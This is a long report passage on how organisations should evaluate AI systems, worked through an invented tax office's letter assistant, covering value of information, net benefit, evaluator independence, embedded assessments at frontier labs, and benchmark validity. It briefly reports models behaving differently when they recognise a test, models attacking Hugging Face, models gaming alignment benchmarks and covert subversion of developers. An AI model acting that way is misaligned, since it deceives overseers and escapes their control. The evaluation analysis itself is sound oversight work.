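Testing costs money and delays any benefit, so the office also needs to know how much testing is worthwhile. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the expected result when the decision-maker makes the best use of it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines this value as the expected loss that a signal could prevent.

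Suppose that the head of the invented office thinks there is a 70% chance that the assistant is better than present practice. If it is, adopting it will gain the office 200,000 euros over the life of the contract. If it isn't, adopting it will lose 400,000 euros in rework, refunds and complaints. Stopping gains and loses nothing. Adopting without a test is then worth

0.7 × 200,000 − 0.3 × 400,000 = 20,000 euros.

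This is slightly better than stopping. With perfect information, the office would adopt only a good assistant, for an expected value of 0.7 × 200,000 = 140,000 euros. Perfect information adds 120,000 euros, so no test can be worth more than that for this decision.

A real test makes mistakes. Suppose that it passes 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| Test result | Assistant is better | Assistant is worse |
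|---|---|---|
| Pass, so the office adopts | 63% chance, gain of 200,000 euros | 6% chance, loss of 400,000 euros |
| Fail, so the office stops | 7% chance, gain of 200,000 euros forgone | 24% chance, loss of 400,000 euros avoided |

With the test, the expected value is

0.63 × 200,000 − 0.06 × 400,000 = 102,000 euros.

The test is therefore worth 102,000 − 20,000 = 82,000 euros. The office should pay for it if it costs less than that, counting the reviewers' time and the cost of delay.

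The 20% accounts for more than bad luck in sampling. Under the office's strict rule, bad luck alone would let an assistant with a true error rate of 6% or more pass a single test at most about one time in 40. But a bad assistant can also pass because the test letters were easier than next year's, or because clerks checked more carefully while they knew someone was watching. A larger sample would not fix either problem.

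All of the test's value comes from the 31% of cases in which the assistant fails and the office changes its mind. If the head of the office had been 95% confident in the assistant at the start, even a failing result would have left a 70% chance that the assistant was good. That is just enough to justify adopting it, so the head would adopt it whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing. The same is true if the head has already signed the contract or promised the minister a launch date. Testing may still help to find faults to repair, but it cannot inform the decision. Before paying for an evaluation, it is useful to ask the decision-maker which result would lead to a different choice.

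Srivastava applies this reasoning to pilots. The value of perfect information is the most a pilot could be worth, and the organisation then estimates the value of what it could learn from the particular pilot. If that is less than the pilot's cost and there is no other stated reason to run it, Srivastava recommends against it. What the organisation can learn also depends on the kind of pilot. In a shadow run, the system processes real cases but nobody acts on its output, so the run can reveal errors but not savings. If the invented office ran its assistant this way, it would learn how often drafts are wrong but not whether clerks work faster with them.

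These calculations also raise a difficulty for the office's decision rule. With a gain of 200,000 euros and a loss of 400,000, adopting the assistant has a positive expected value once the chance that it is better exceeds two-thirds, but the interval rule requires much stronger evidence. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), written for medical readers, recommends choosing the option with the highest expected utility whether or not the difference is statistically significant. For example, someone hurrying home should take the bus route that averages 30 minutes rather than 35, even if the two intervals overlap.

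The office can defend its rule while more testing is possible and worth the cost, because an interval that includes 6% then only means that testing continues. Vickers et al. (2023) likewise treat the value of information as an appropriate way to account for sampling uncertainty in such decisions. The defence is weaker on the final date. If the interval still includes 6% and the office refuses to adopt an assistant that is probably better, it needs another reason, such as harm to taxpayers that the euro figures leave out or the difficulty of reversing the decision.

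### Turning the cost of errors into a threshold

The two-thirds in this example follows from the ratio between the loss and the gain. Medical researchers use the same relationship to judge tests and prediction models. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the risk of disease at which a patient would just choose treatment, called the threshold probability. At that risk, the expected benefit of treating someone who is ill equals the expected harm of treating someone who is not. If the threshold is *p*, then *p* × benefit = (1 − *p*) × harm, so the harm is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the benefit. Net benefit uses this ratio as an exchange rate:

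Net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of people tested, true positives are people correctly selected for treatment, and false positives are people selected unnecessarily.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example of 100 men who may have prostate cancer, 25 of whom have a dangerous form. Doctors currently biopsy all of them. A new marker would reduce unnecessary biopsies from 75 to 50 but miss three of the dangerous cancers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one dangerous cancer. For a doctor who would do up to 10, the threshold is 10% and the exchange rate is 1/9, meaning that each unnecessary biopsy counts as 1/9 of a dangerous cancer found. The net benefit is then 25% − 75%/9 = 16.7% for biopsying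 everyone and 22% − 50%/9 = 16.4% for using the marker, so biopsying everyone is slightly better. For a doctor who would do only five, the threshold is 20% and the marker is better (9.5% against 6.3%).

The method can show that even a well-established tool doesn't improve a decision. Vickers and colleagues cite a British study of models that predict heart disease, in which the Framingham model had zero or negative net benefit at one widely used threshold. Doctors using that threshold would have done at least as well by treating nobody as by following the model.

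The same formula settles how many lost objections the invented tax office should tolerate. Of 1,000 letters, 120 were formal objections, and the assistant flagged 90 of them along with 10 other letters. The alternative is to have a specialist read everything. If the office would have a specialist read at most 10 letters to find one objection, the exchange rate is again 1/9:

- **Using the assistant's flags:** 0.090 − 0.010/9 ≈ 0.089
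- **Sending every letter to the specialist:** 0.120 − 0.880/9 ≈ 0.022

The assistant is clearly the better option here. But the two options are equal if saving one objection is worth reading 30 letters, and if it is worth more than that, the specialist should read everything. The head of the office may find it hard to say whether F1 should exceed 0.95, but can probably say whether saving one person's objection justifies reading 30 letters.

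Criteria such as "95% accurate" are often convenient round numbers, and a team may choose one because its system already meets it. To calculate net benefit, the team has to state what it would give up to avoid each kind of error. People will disagree about these trade-offs, so Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable values. If one option has the highest net benefit across the whole range, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. They argue that if nobody can name even a rough threshold for acting on a model's predictions, people can't use those predictions to make a decision.

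Net benefit suits systems that select cases for some action, such as the older predictive systems that flag claims or rank applicants. It suits systems that draft letters less well, because a draft can be wrong in many ways, some more serious than others. It also assumes that people act on the prediction, but a clerk may ignore a flag. Vickers and colleagues suggest that in some cases evaluators should also study what people do with a model and what happens as a result.

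Some harms cannot be converted into money. A taxpayer who loses the right to appeal is harmed by more than the cost of a corrected letter, and this loss may fall mainly on people who find official letters hard to read. Schwartz and Waters want evaluations to establish who consistently benefits from a system and who bears the new risks, which an average in euros cannot show. Srivastava treats some harms as vetoes, which no projected saving can outweigh. The invented office could refuse to adopt the assistant if a test letter disclosed one taxpayer's details to another, or if errors rose among people writing in a second language.

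Vetoes have limits too. Even if a test of 1,000 letters finds no disclosures, the true rate could still be about three in 1,000. If the office treated every serious error as grounds for a veto, it would also have to reject its current practice.

### Continuing, adapting or pausing

Few small organisations will calculate the value of a test. *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) reports interviews, conducted for IDinsight, with organisations that use AI in health, justice and social programmes. IDinsight is a non-profit that is developing a guide to evaluation for such organisations. An earlier framework had set out four levels to evaluate: the model's outputs, the product, users' behaviour, and the social outcome. In practice, teams started with whatever uncertainty mattered most instead of working through the levels in order, and tried to learn enough in time to decide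 whether to continue, adapt or pause.

Some teams were unsure whether their tool was safe, and others whether anyone would use it. RightWalk Foundation had an AI agent meant to make a government apprenticeship portal easier to use. Early on, it evaluated whether the agent helped people find their way through the service, and left the choice of the cheapest model for later. Cliniva, which provides primary health care for women, built a WhatsApp chatbot that worked well enough and took it straight to users for their reactions.

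This agrees with the arithmetic above, since a team learns most from a test that could change its next step. If nobody wants the chatbot, perfecting its answers wastes money. The approach is riskier where a bad answer during the trial could hurt someone, as in health care. Most of the teams said they ran some checks on the model alongside their other work, with the depth depending on risk and resources.

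Teams also relied on early signs because the outcomes they cared about would take years to appear and randomised trials were too slow and expensive. Intelehealth, which supports remote doctors, looked at consultation time and diagnostic accuracy, while RightWalk looked at whether people completed administrative tasks more easily. Such signs can be ambiguous. Fuletra and You note that users may drop out because of the model, the design, unclear content or mistaken expectations, so the same dropout rate could support adapting the product or pausing it.

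Their article briefly summarizes what practitioners said about themselves. It doesn't cover how many teams worked in each way, whether their decisions turned out well, or whether any team decided in advance what would make it pause. Doing so takes almost no effort. Before its first trial, a team like RightWalk's could write down that it will continue if more applicants finish the process with the agent than without it, adapt the agent if applicants start but give up, and pause if the agent sends people to the wrong scheme.

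## Choosing the evaluators and securing access

A rule written in advance still leaves many decisions to the people who apply it. In the invented tax office, somebody has to pick the test letters, judge whether a vague sentence about a deadline counts as a material error, and decide how hard to look for faults. The team setting up the assistant could do this work, or a separate team within the office, such as internal audit, or a third party outside both the office and the vendor. The table gives a general judgement of how they compare.

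| | Building team | Separate internal team | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of context | Best on the system, often good on its use | Good on the organisation, weaker on the system | Weak at first, but may know more about how evaluations go wrong |
| Access | Everything the team holds | Most things, if leaders insist | Whatever the contract secures |
| Conflict of interest | Judges its own work | Shares an employer with the builders | Depends on who selects and pays it, and on its hopes of future work |
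| Cost | Lowest | Moderate | Highest, including staff time spent on briefing |
| Credibility with outsiders | Low | Moderate | High if its terms are public and sound |

### The case for evaluating in-house

People who work with a system every day know which errors matter. A clerk in the invented office would see that a wrong form number is a nuisance, while a missing sentence about the right to appeal could cost somebody money. Staff can also look at any letter, draft or log without negotiating access, and confidential tax details never leave the building. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company brings in outsiders partly to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own, which implies that insiders start well ahead.

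In-house evaluators can also repeat a test whenever something changes. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) estimate that a leading company releases a new model about every two months on average, and argue that evaluators must reassess a finding when a new version goes into use. An outsider's annual report may therefore describe a version that nobody uses any more. When a test fails, the team that built the system can also find and fix the fault.

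Outside evaluators are also scarce, and some are less independent than they seem. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. They argue for independent verification but accept that internal testing, or compliance with a sector's existing rules, is sometimes enough, depending on how the AI is used. For example, an organisation might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening may justify an outside evaluation.

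### The case for outsiders

A team that evaluates its own work can get too good a result without being dishonest. It will test for the problems it thought of while building, and it will read an ambiguous draft the way it meant it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, suggests in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that third parties could reduce such conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. A separate internal team offers some of the same benefits. Auditors, for example, lose nothing if the assistant fails, although they may work for the same head who promised the minister a launch date.

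The invented office can estimate what an outsider is worth. Its test passed 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, which made the expected value of the decision 102,000 euros. Suppose that the building team, running the same test, would let through 35% of bad systems because it gives doubtful drafts the benefit of the doubt. The expected value would fall to

0.63 × 200,000 − 0.105 × 400,000 = 84,000 euros.

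For this decision, the office should pay an outsider up to 18,000 euros more than it would pay its own team. If both would score the drafts equally strictly, using the outsider would not improve the decision.

This calculation leaves out the credibility that outsiders can still add. Taxpayers cannot inspect the test letters, so they have to trust somebody's account of them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for using outside evaluators, saying that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

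A small organisation can have its own staff review all the replies and an outsider recheck a sample. Suppose the office's reviewers find 40 material errors in 1,000 replies, few enough for adoption under its rule. An outsider then rereads a random 150 of the 960 replies that passed and finds three more errors. At that rate, the reviewers missed about 19 errors, so the true total is nearer 59, or 5.9%. The office can no longer rule out an error rate of 6% and would have to keep testing. A recheck of this size is better at revealing lenient scoring than at ruling it out, because even if the outsider found no errors, the reviewers could have missed errors in about 2% of the replies they passed.

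### What evaluators can learn from each kind of access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should have at least "black-box" access, meaning access to a system's outputs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and works however the system is built. Evaluators can also query an AI system as often as they like. The results may not match how the system behaves in practice, although the paper says they are guaranteed to, because the tested version may not be the one in use and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, cites the group's joint research with OpenAI as showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

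*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for two further kinds of access. Access to a model's internals, such as its parameters, lets auditors mount stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, and train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. Access to the developer's code, data and documents lets them examine how the model was built and aim their tests better. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since the first leaves open when auditors need more than the minimum.

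By 2026, the debate had shifted from the models to the companies developing them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that the risks of the most capable models depend on how developers use and govern them internally. It recommends embedded assessments, which give outsiders much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

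The table sets out roughly which claims each kind of access can support.

| Access | Claim it can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | This version gave these answers to these inputs | Why it did so, and what people do with the answers |
| Logs and complaints | The system behaved this way in real use | Anything nobody recorded |
| Data | The test letters were not among the training examples; certain groups are missing | How much this affects results |
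| Code and configuration | A fault comes from the instructions, the search function or another part | How staff work around the fault |
| Model internals | The model resists strong attacks, or has abilities that ordinary tests miss | Whether a better method would find more |
| Documents | The organisation set these rules and approved these changes | Whether people follow the rules |
| Staff | Work is done this way in practice, according to those who do it | Whether their accounts are accurate |

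Short deadlines limit all of these. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded very fast evaluations, which leaves outside evaluators unable to reach confident conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

The evidence is also often divided between two organisations. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish upstream information, which the developer holds about how it built a model, from downstream information about what happens in use, which the deploying organisation holds if anyone has collected it. The invented office could show an outsider its logs but not the vendor's test results. In a real case, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system, and failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data when asked.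 An office buying a system should therefore write the vendor's duty to supply evidence into the purchase contract, while it can still decline to buy.

### From access to evidence

After the companies promised access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make the results useful. Even evaluators with full access would face two problems. First, they need something definite to check, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could verify or falsify. Second, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

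Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around the developer's own safety claims and trying to prove them wrong. One claim in its pilot with OpenAI is that, during internal use, models have not attempted subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions. A single confirmed attempt in the logs would refute that claim, so evaluators know which records to request. However, a developer may choose claims that are easy to defend, so the evaluator should be free to add others, including those that users or affected people care about.

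Specific claims also make an ordinary product easier to evaluate. If the invented office's vendor states that no draft contains another taxpayer's details, an evaluator can search the drafts, whereas no amount of access will settle whether the assistant is "trustworthy".

### Terms to agree in writing

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators. Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands. The first large test came in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The table compares the demands with the pilots' published terms, mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

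| Minimum condition | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no reward tied to findings | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations with different tasks |
| Publication, with time-limited redactions only for critical interests, and a direct line to the board | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. A board committee gets the full report |
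| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Not among the terms Transluce lists |
| Access like that of senior staff doing similar work, and candid talks with employees | Selected models, tests and records. Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who approach it without prior approval |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers told NPR that the pilots fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. One of them, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that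 it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but agrees that they don't meet Altman's promise.

These agreements are still useful models for much smaller ones. An organisation hiring an evaluator should settle at least the following points before work starts:

- **Scope.** Kalkar and colleagues recommend a written plan that names the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected and the evidence needed. The findings then apply only within those limits.
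- **Payment.** The client pays for completed stages of work, whatever the evaluator finds. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying more for each failure discovered, which would reward exaggeration, and selling repair work to the organisation under evaluation.
- **Editorial control and publication.** The client may correct facts and ask for redactions, but it cannot change conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.
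- **Confidentiality.** The evaluator works in a controlled environment and removes personal details from anything it publishes. The agreement should list what is confidential, because a phrase like "non-public information" could cover almost everything an evaluator learns.
- **Statements by staff.** Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing hearsay, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo can at least report a refusal to confirm.

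The agreement must also cover refused access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would go further by requiring a company that objects to a request to propose an alternative, and having a neutral arbitrator make a binding decision. "Insufficient evidence" would be a legitimate finding, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The invented office can get most of this benefit without an arbitrator by deciding in advance not to adopt the assistant for any type of letter about which the vendor refuses evidence.

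### Checking for conflicts of interest

A ban on payment tied to findings does not remove other conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes a longer standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for disclosing them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, shows that the checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

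Bak-Coleman also worries about ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but it does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and none of these cases proves that a conflict changed a finding. But they show why a contract should require evaluators to disclose past jobs, current offers and investors, as well as present employment.

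An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with. An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next study has a reason to be lenient in the current one, even if it works for free. Longer contracts would weaken that incentive, and so would letting someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

### Who should pay

There is no agreement on how to fund this work. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said, when announcing the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. The announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow a company to pay its evaluator if the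 fee doesn't depend on the findings and the two have no other significant business together. Accenture also helps organisations deploy AI, so readers of its reports would need to know how much of that business involves Anthropic.

Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Donors are left to cover the remaining costs, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

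Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it. They point to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. The banks' power to choose mattered at least as much as the fees. When evaluators work for free, the company still chooses them, as OpenAI chose its four assessors. With a common fund, the company would neither choose the evaluator nor pay it directly, so this arrangement would protect the evaluator's independence better than the others. But it would need legislation and several institutions that don't exist yet. All four people behind the proposal belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, a field that would gain from the guaranteed demand.

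### Who should accredit evaluators

Many US proposals rely on independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the main state laws and federal proposals as of October 2026. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

| Law or proposal | Status in 2026 | What it would do | Who approves evaluators |
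|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Creates a designation for verification organisations, but requires nobody to use one | State Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | Pilots up to five organisations that assess systems voluntarily submitted | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Requires annual audits of large frontier developers for catastrophic risks from 2028 | Not specified; auditors must be competent and financially independent |
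| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Creates a voluntary licence | State attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Sets up twice-yearly audits of frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July | Requires assessments of very large frontier developers every six months | Department of Commerce |

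Most of these give the job to a government agency. Kalkar and colleagues think a non-governmental body might do it better, because it could be less exposed to political change and limits on public salaries. Their model is ABET, the non-profit that accredits US engineering degrees. They insist that whoever approves evaluators should not carry out evaluations, and that each approval should cover only a particular kind of work. An evaluator who is competent to test classroom tutors may not be competent in cybersecurity.

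Accreditation won't help much if the scheme around it is badly designed. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poor scheme could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's hiring-audit law, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change much. Some of the new provisions deserve scrutiny for whether they protect companies more than the public. Connecticut lets verified companies use their verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, and the federal discussion draft would shield verification organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Such protections may attract participants, but they also make a careless approval more harmful to the public.

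The mandatory schemes among these concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, so the invented tax office would learn little from them about its letters. An office hiring an evaluator today has to vet the candidates itself. It could request a past report from each candidate and ask who paid for that work, whether any staff have worked for the vendor in the last four years, and what the candidate did the last time a client refused it access.

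## Choosing measures and running the tests

Once the invented tax office has an evaluator, it still has to define "material error" as something people can observe and count. Whether an error is material depends on how the letter affects the taxpayer, but most taxpayers never report back. The evaluator therefore needs signs that a reader can find in the letter, such as a wrong deadline, a wrong amount, a repealed rule or a missing sentence about the right to appeal.

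The evaluator must then check that these signs track the quality the office cares about. The evaluator could give 50 replies to two experienced tax lawyers, ask which ones would mislead a taxpayer, and compare their answers with the list's results. If the lawyers object to a reply that the list passes, perhaps because it buries a correct deadline in the fourth paragraph, the list is incomplete. If the list fails replies that the lawyers consider harmless, it is measuring something other than whether a reply is misleading. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

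Convenient measures often fail this check. El Filali and Bedar describe ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. If the office used ROUGE to compare drafts with letters that clerks had sent, a draft that matched the clerk's letter but wrongly allowed 60 days for an appeal instead of 30 would score almost perfectly. An accurate reply in plainer language would score much lower.

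### How often benchmarks fall short

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held up to 2024. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended quality, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

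Reusing existing material often causes problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers. The tax office would have the same problem if it tested its assistant on trainee exam questions, in which every income is a round number. Format can also distort a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, where a correct answer may be marked wrong because of its punctuation.

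These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately. The review also predates most benchmarks for agents, but those have similar faults. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, reports that audits frequently find brittle or incomplete automatic checkers, leaked test items, and missing statistical tests.

A benchmark's answer key may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 with reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84% against this key.

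Benchmarks can also become saturated, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define as no longer reliably distinguishing the best models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. From this ratio, *R*, they calculated an index, exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation.

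The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the noise is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate. A benchmark with 1,000 questions therefore counts as if it had about 32. If its best model scores 90% and its fifth-best 87%, the index is 0.87, but it would be 0.01 using all 1,000 questions. When they tried the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is much less so.

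The study also found that keeping test questions private did not prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger test sets and questions curated by experts seemed to help more. A one-point lead on an old benchmark is therefore a poor reason for a buyer to prefer one model. Saturation matters less to a buyer who only needs to know whether a system is good enough, since the top models may all have mastered the task.

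### Right once or right every time

A typical score is an average over single tries, which can hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

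Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The drop still matters because an office that answers thousands of letters depends on long runs of correct replies. But the figures do not transfer directly to other tasks. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little for typed letters.

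The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails different tasks each time. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which researchers gave agents each task five times. Suppose the invented office runs 100 letters through its assistant five times each and finds 20 errors in the 500 drafts. If the same four letters went wrong every time, the office can find out what they have in common and send such letters to a clerk, but it can't do this if 20 different letters each went wrong once.

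The Princeton researchers also recommend rewording requests without changing their meaning, since agents often fail on trivial variations, and recording how severe each failure is and whether the system can predict its own errors. In their study, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. Newer models may do better, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

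### Five ways to test

The table below compares the main sources of outcome evidence, with a possible use of each in the invented tax office.

| Method | What it is good for | Main weakness | Invented tax office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Narrowing a list of models cheaply | Somebody else's tasks, usually without the rest of the system | Rule out models that read the office's language poorly |
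| Purpose-built cases | Finding the errors that matter in this use | Take work to prepare, and miss what nobody thought of | Run past letters through the assistant |
| Expert ratings | Judging text that has no single right answer | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree | Have tax lawyers mark material errors |
| Model judges | Scoring thousands of outputs after every change | Make errors of their own | Screen drafts for missing appeal rights |
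| Field trials | Seeing what people do with the system | Slow, and mistakes can reach real people | Compare clerks working with and without the assistant |

An office can use them roughly in this order, so that it eliminates poor systems with cheap tests before running expensive ones. The purpose-built cases should include a random sample of past letters, to estimate how often the assistant will make errors, and a separate set of deliberately difficult letters, to reveal how it fails. If the office mixes the two sets, the error rate will depend on how many difficult letters its staff happened to write.

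Expert ratings are often the standard for judging the other methods, but experts are less consistent than this role suggests. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 graders in computing education who used the same marking scheme and hardly agreed. They were inconsistent even when they marked the same work twice. In one set of British medical exams, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. The paper presents an AI-based exam, which creates an incentive to stress the faults of human graders. A specific question such as "Does this letter state the right deadline?" also leaves less room for disagreement than a general mark. The office can measure disagreement by having two reviewers separately mark the same 100 replies. It can then tighten the definition of a material error wherever their marks differ.

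Model judges are fast and cheap, but as El Filali and Bedar note, their biases affect the scores. Automation can also distort what an office chooses to measure. A judge can easily check whether a letter mentions the right to appeal, so the office may count mentions when it wanted to know whether taxpayers would understand them.

### Studying systems in use

The first four methods don't show whether clerks will read the drafts closely or stop using the assistant after a week. Schwartz and Waters want to study such behaviour on a large scale through FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, at Virginia State University. They start from "user entropy", Waters's term for the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret outputs and adapt a tool to their own purposes. FRAME would measure this variation, which benchmarks treat as noise.

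The proposal distinguishes three layers of evidence. Benchmarks give abstract knowledge of what a model can do in principle. Pilots, audits and user studies give contextual knowledge of what happened in one setting. Systematic knowledge covers patterns across many organisations over time, and Schwartz and Waters think leaders need this layer most and seldom get it. In a workplace study they cite, employees juggled more tasks and did more intense, fragmented work, whereas abstract measures might have led managers to expect higher productivity.

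FRAME would have two main parts, a testing sandbox and a metrics hub. In the sandbox, large panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned the systems. The hub would turn these records into regular indicators of a system's usefulness, friction and resilience. By sponsoring the trials, organisations could learn about conditions like their own without building their own testing systems or exposing their data.

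This plan has no results yet. Paid participants working on substitute tasks may also behave differently from employees. A panel could show that people tend to approve fluent drafts without checking the dates, but we still wouldn't know whether a tax clerk with 40 letters left at four o'clock does the same. Combining methods has at least a small precedent. In its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) used model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field testing together, and collected both expert judgements and the testers' own impressions.

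### Why a result may not carry over

Even a well-run trial may give little guidance about another setting. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 show how far results can differ:

- **Sierra Leone.** Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of typical progress there, and stronger students gained most.
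- **Tennessee.** Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools that used the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and resembled those from the site without the tutor, which students seldom used.
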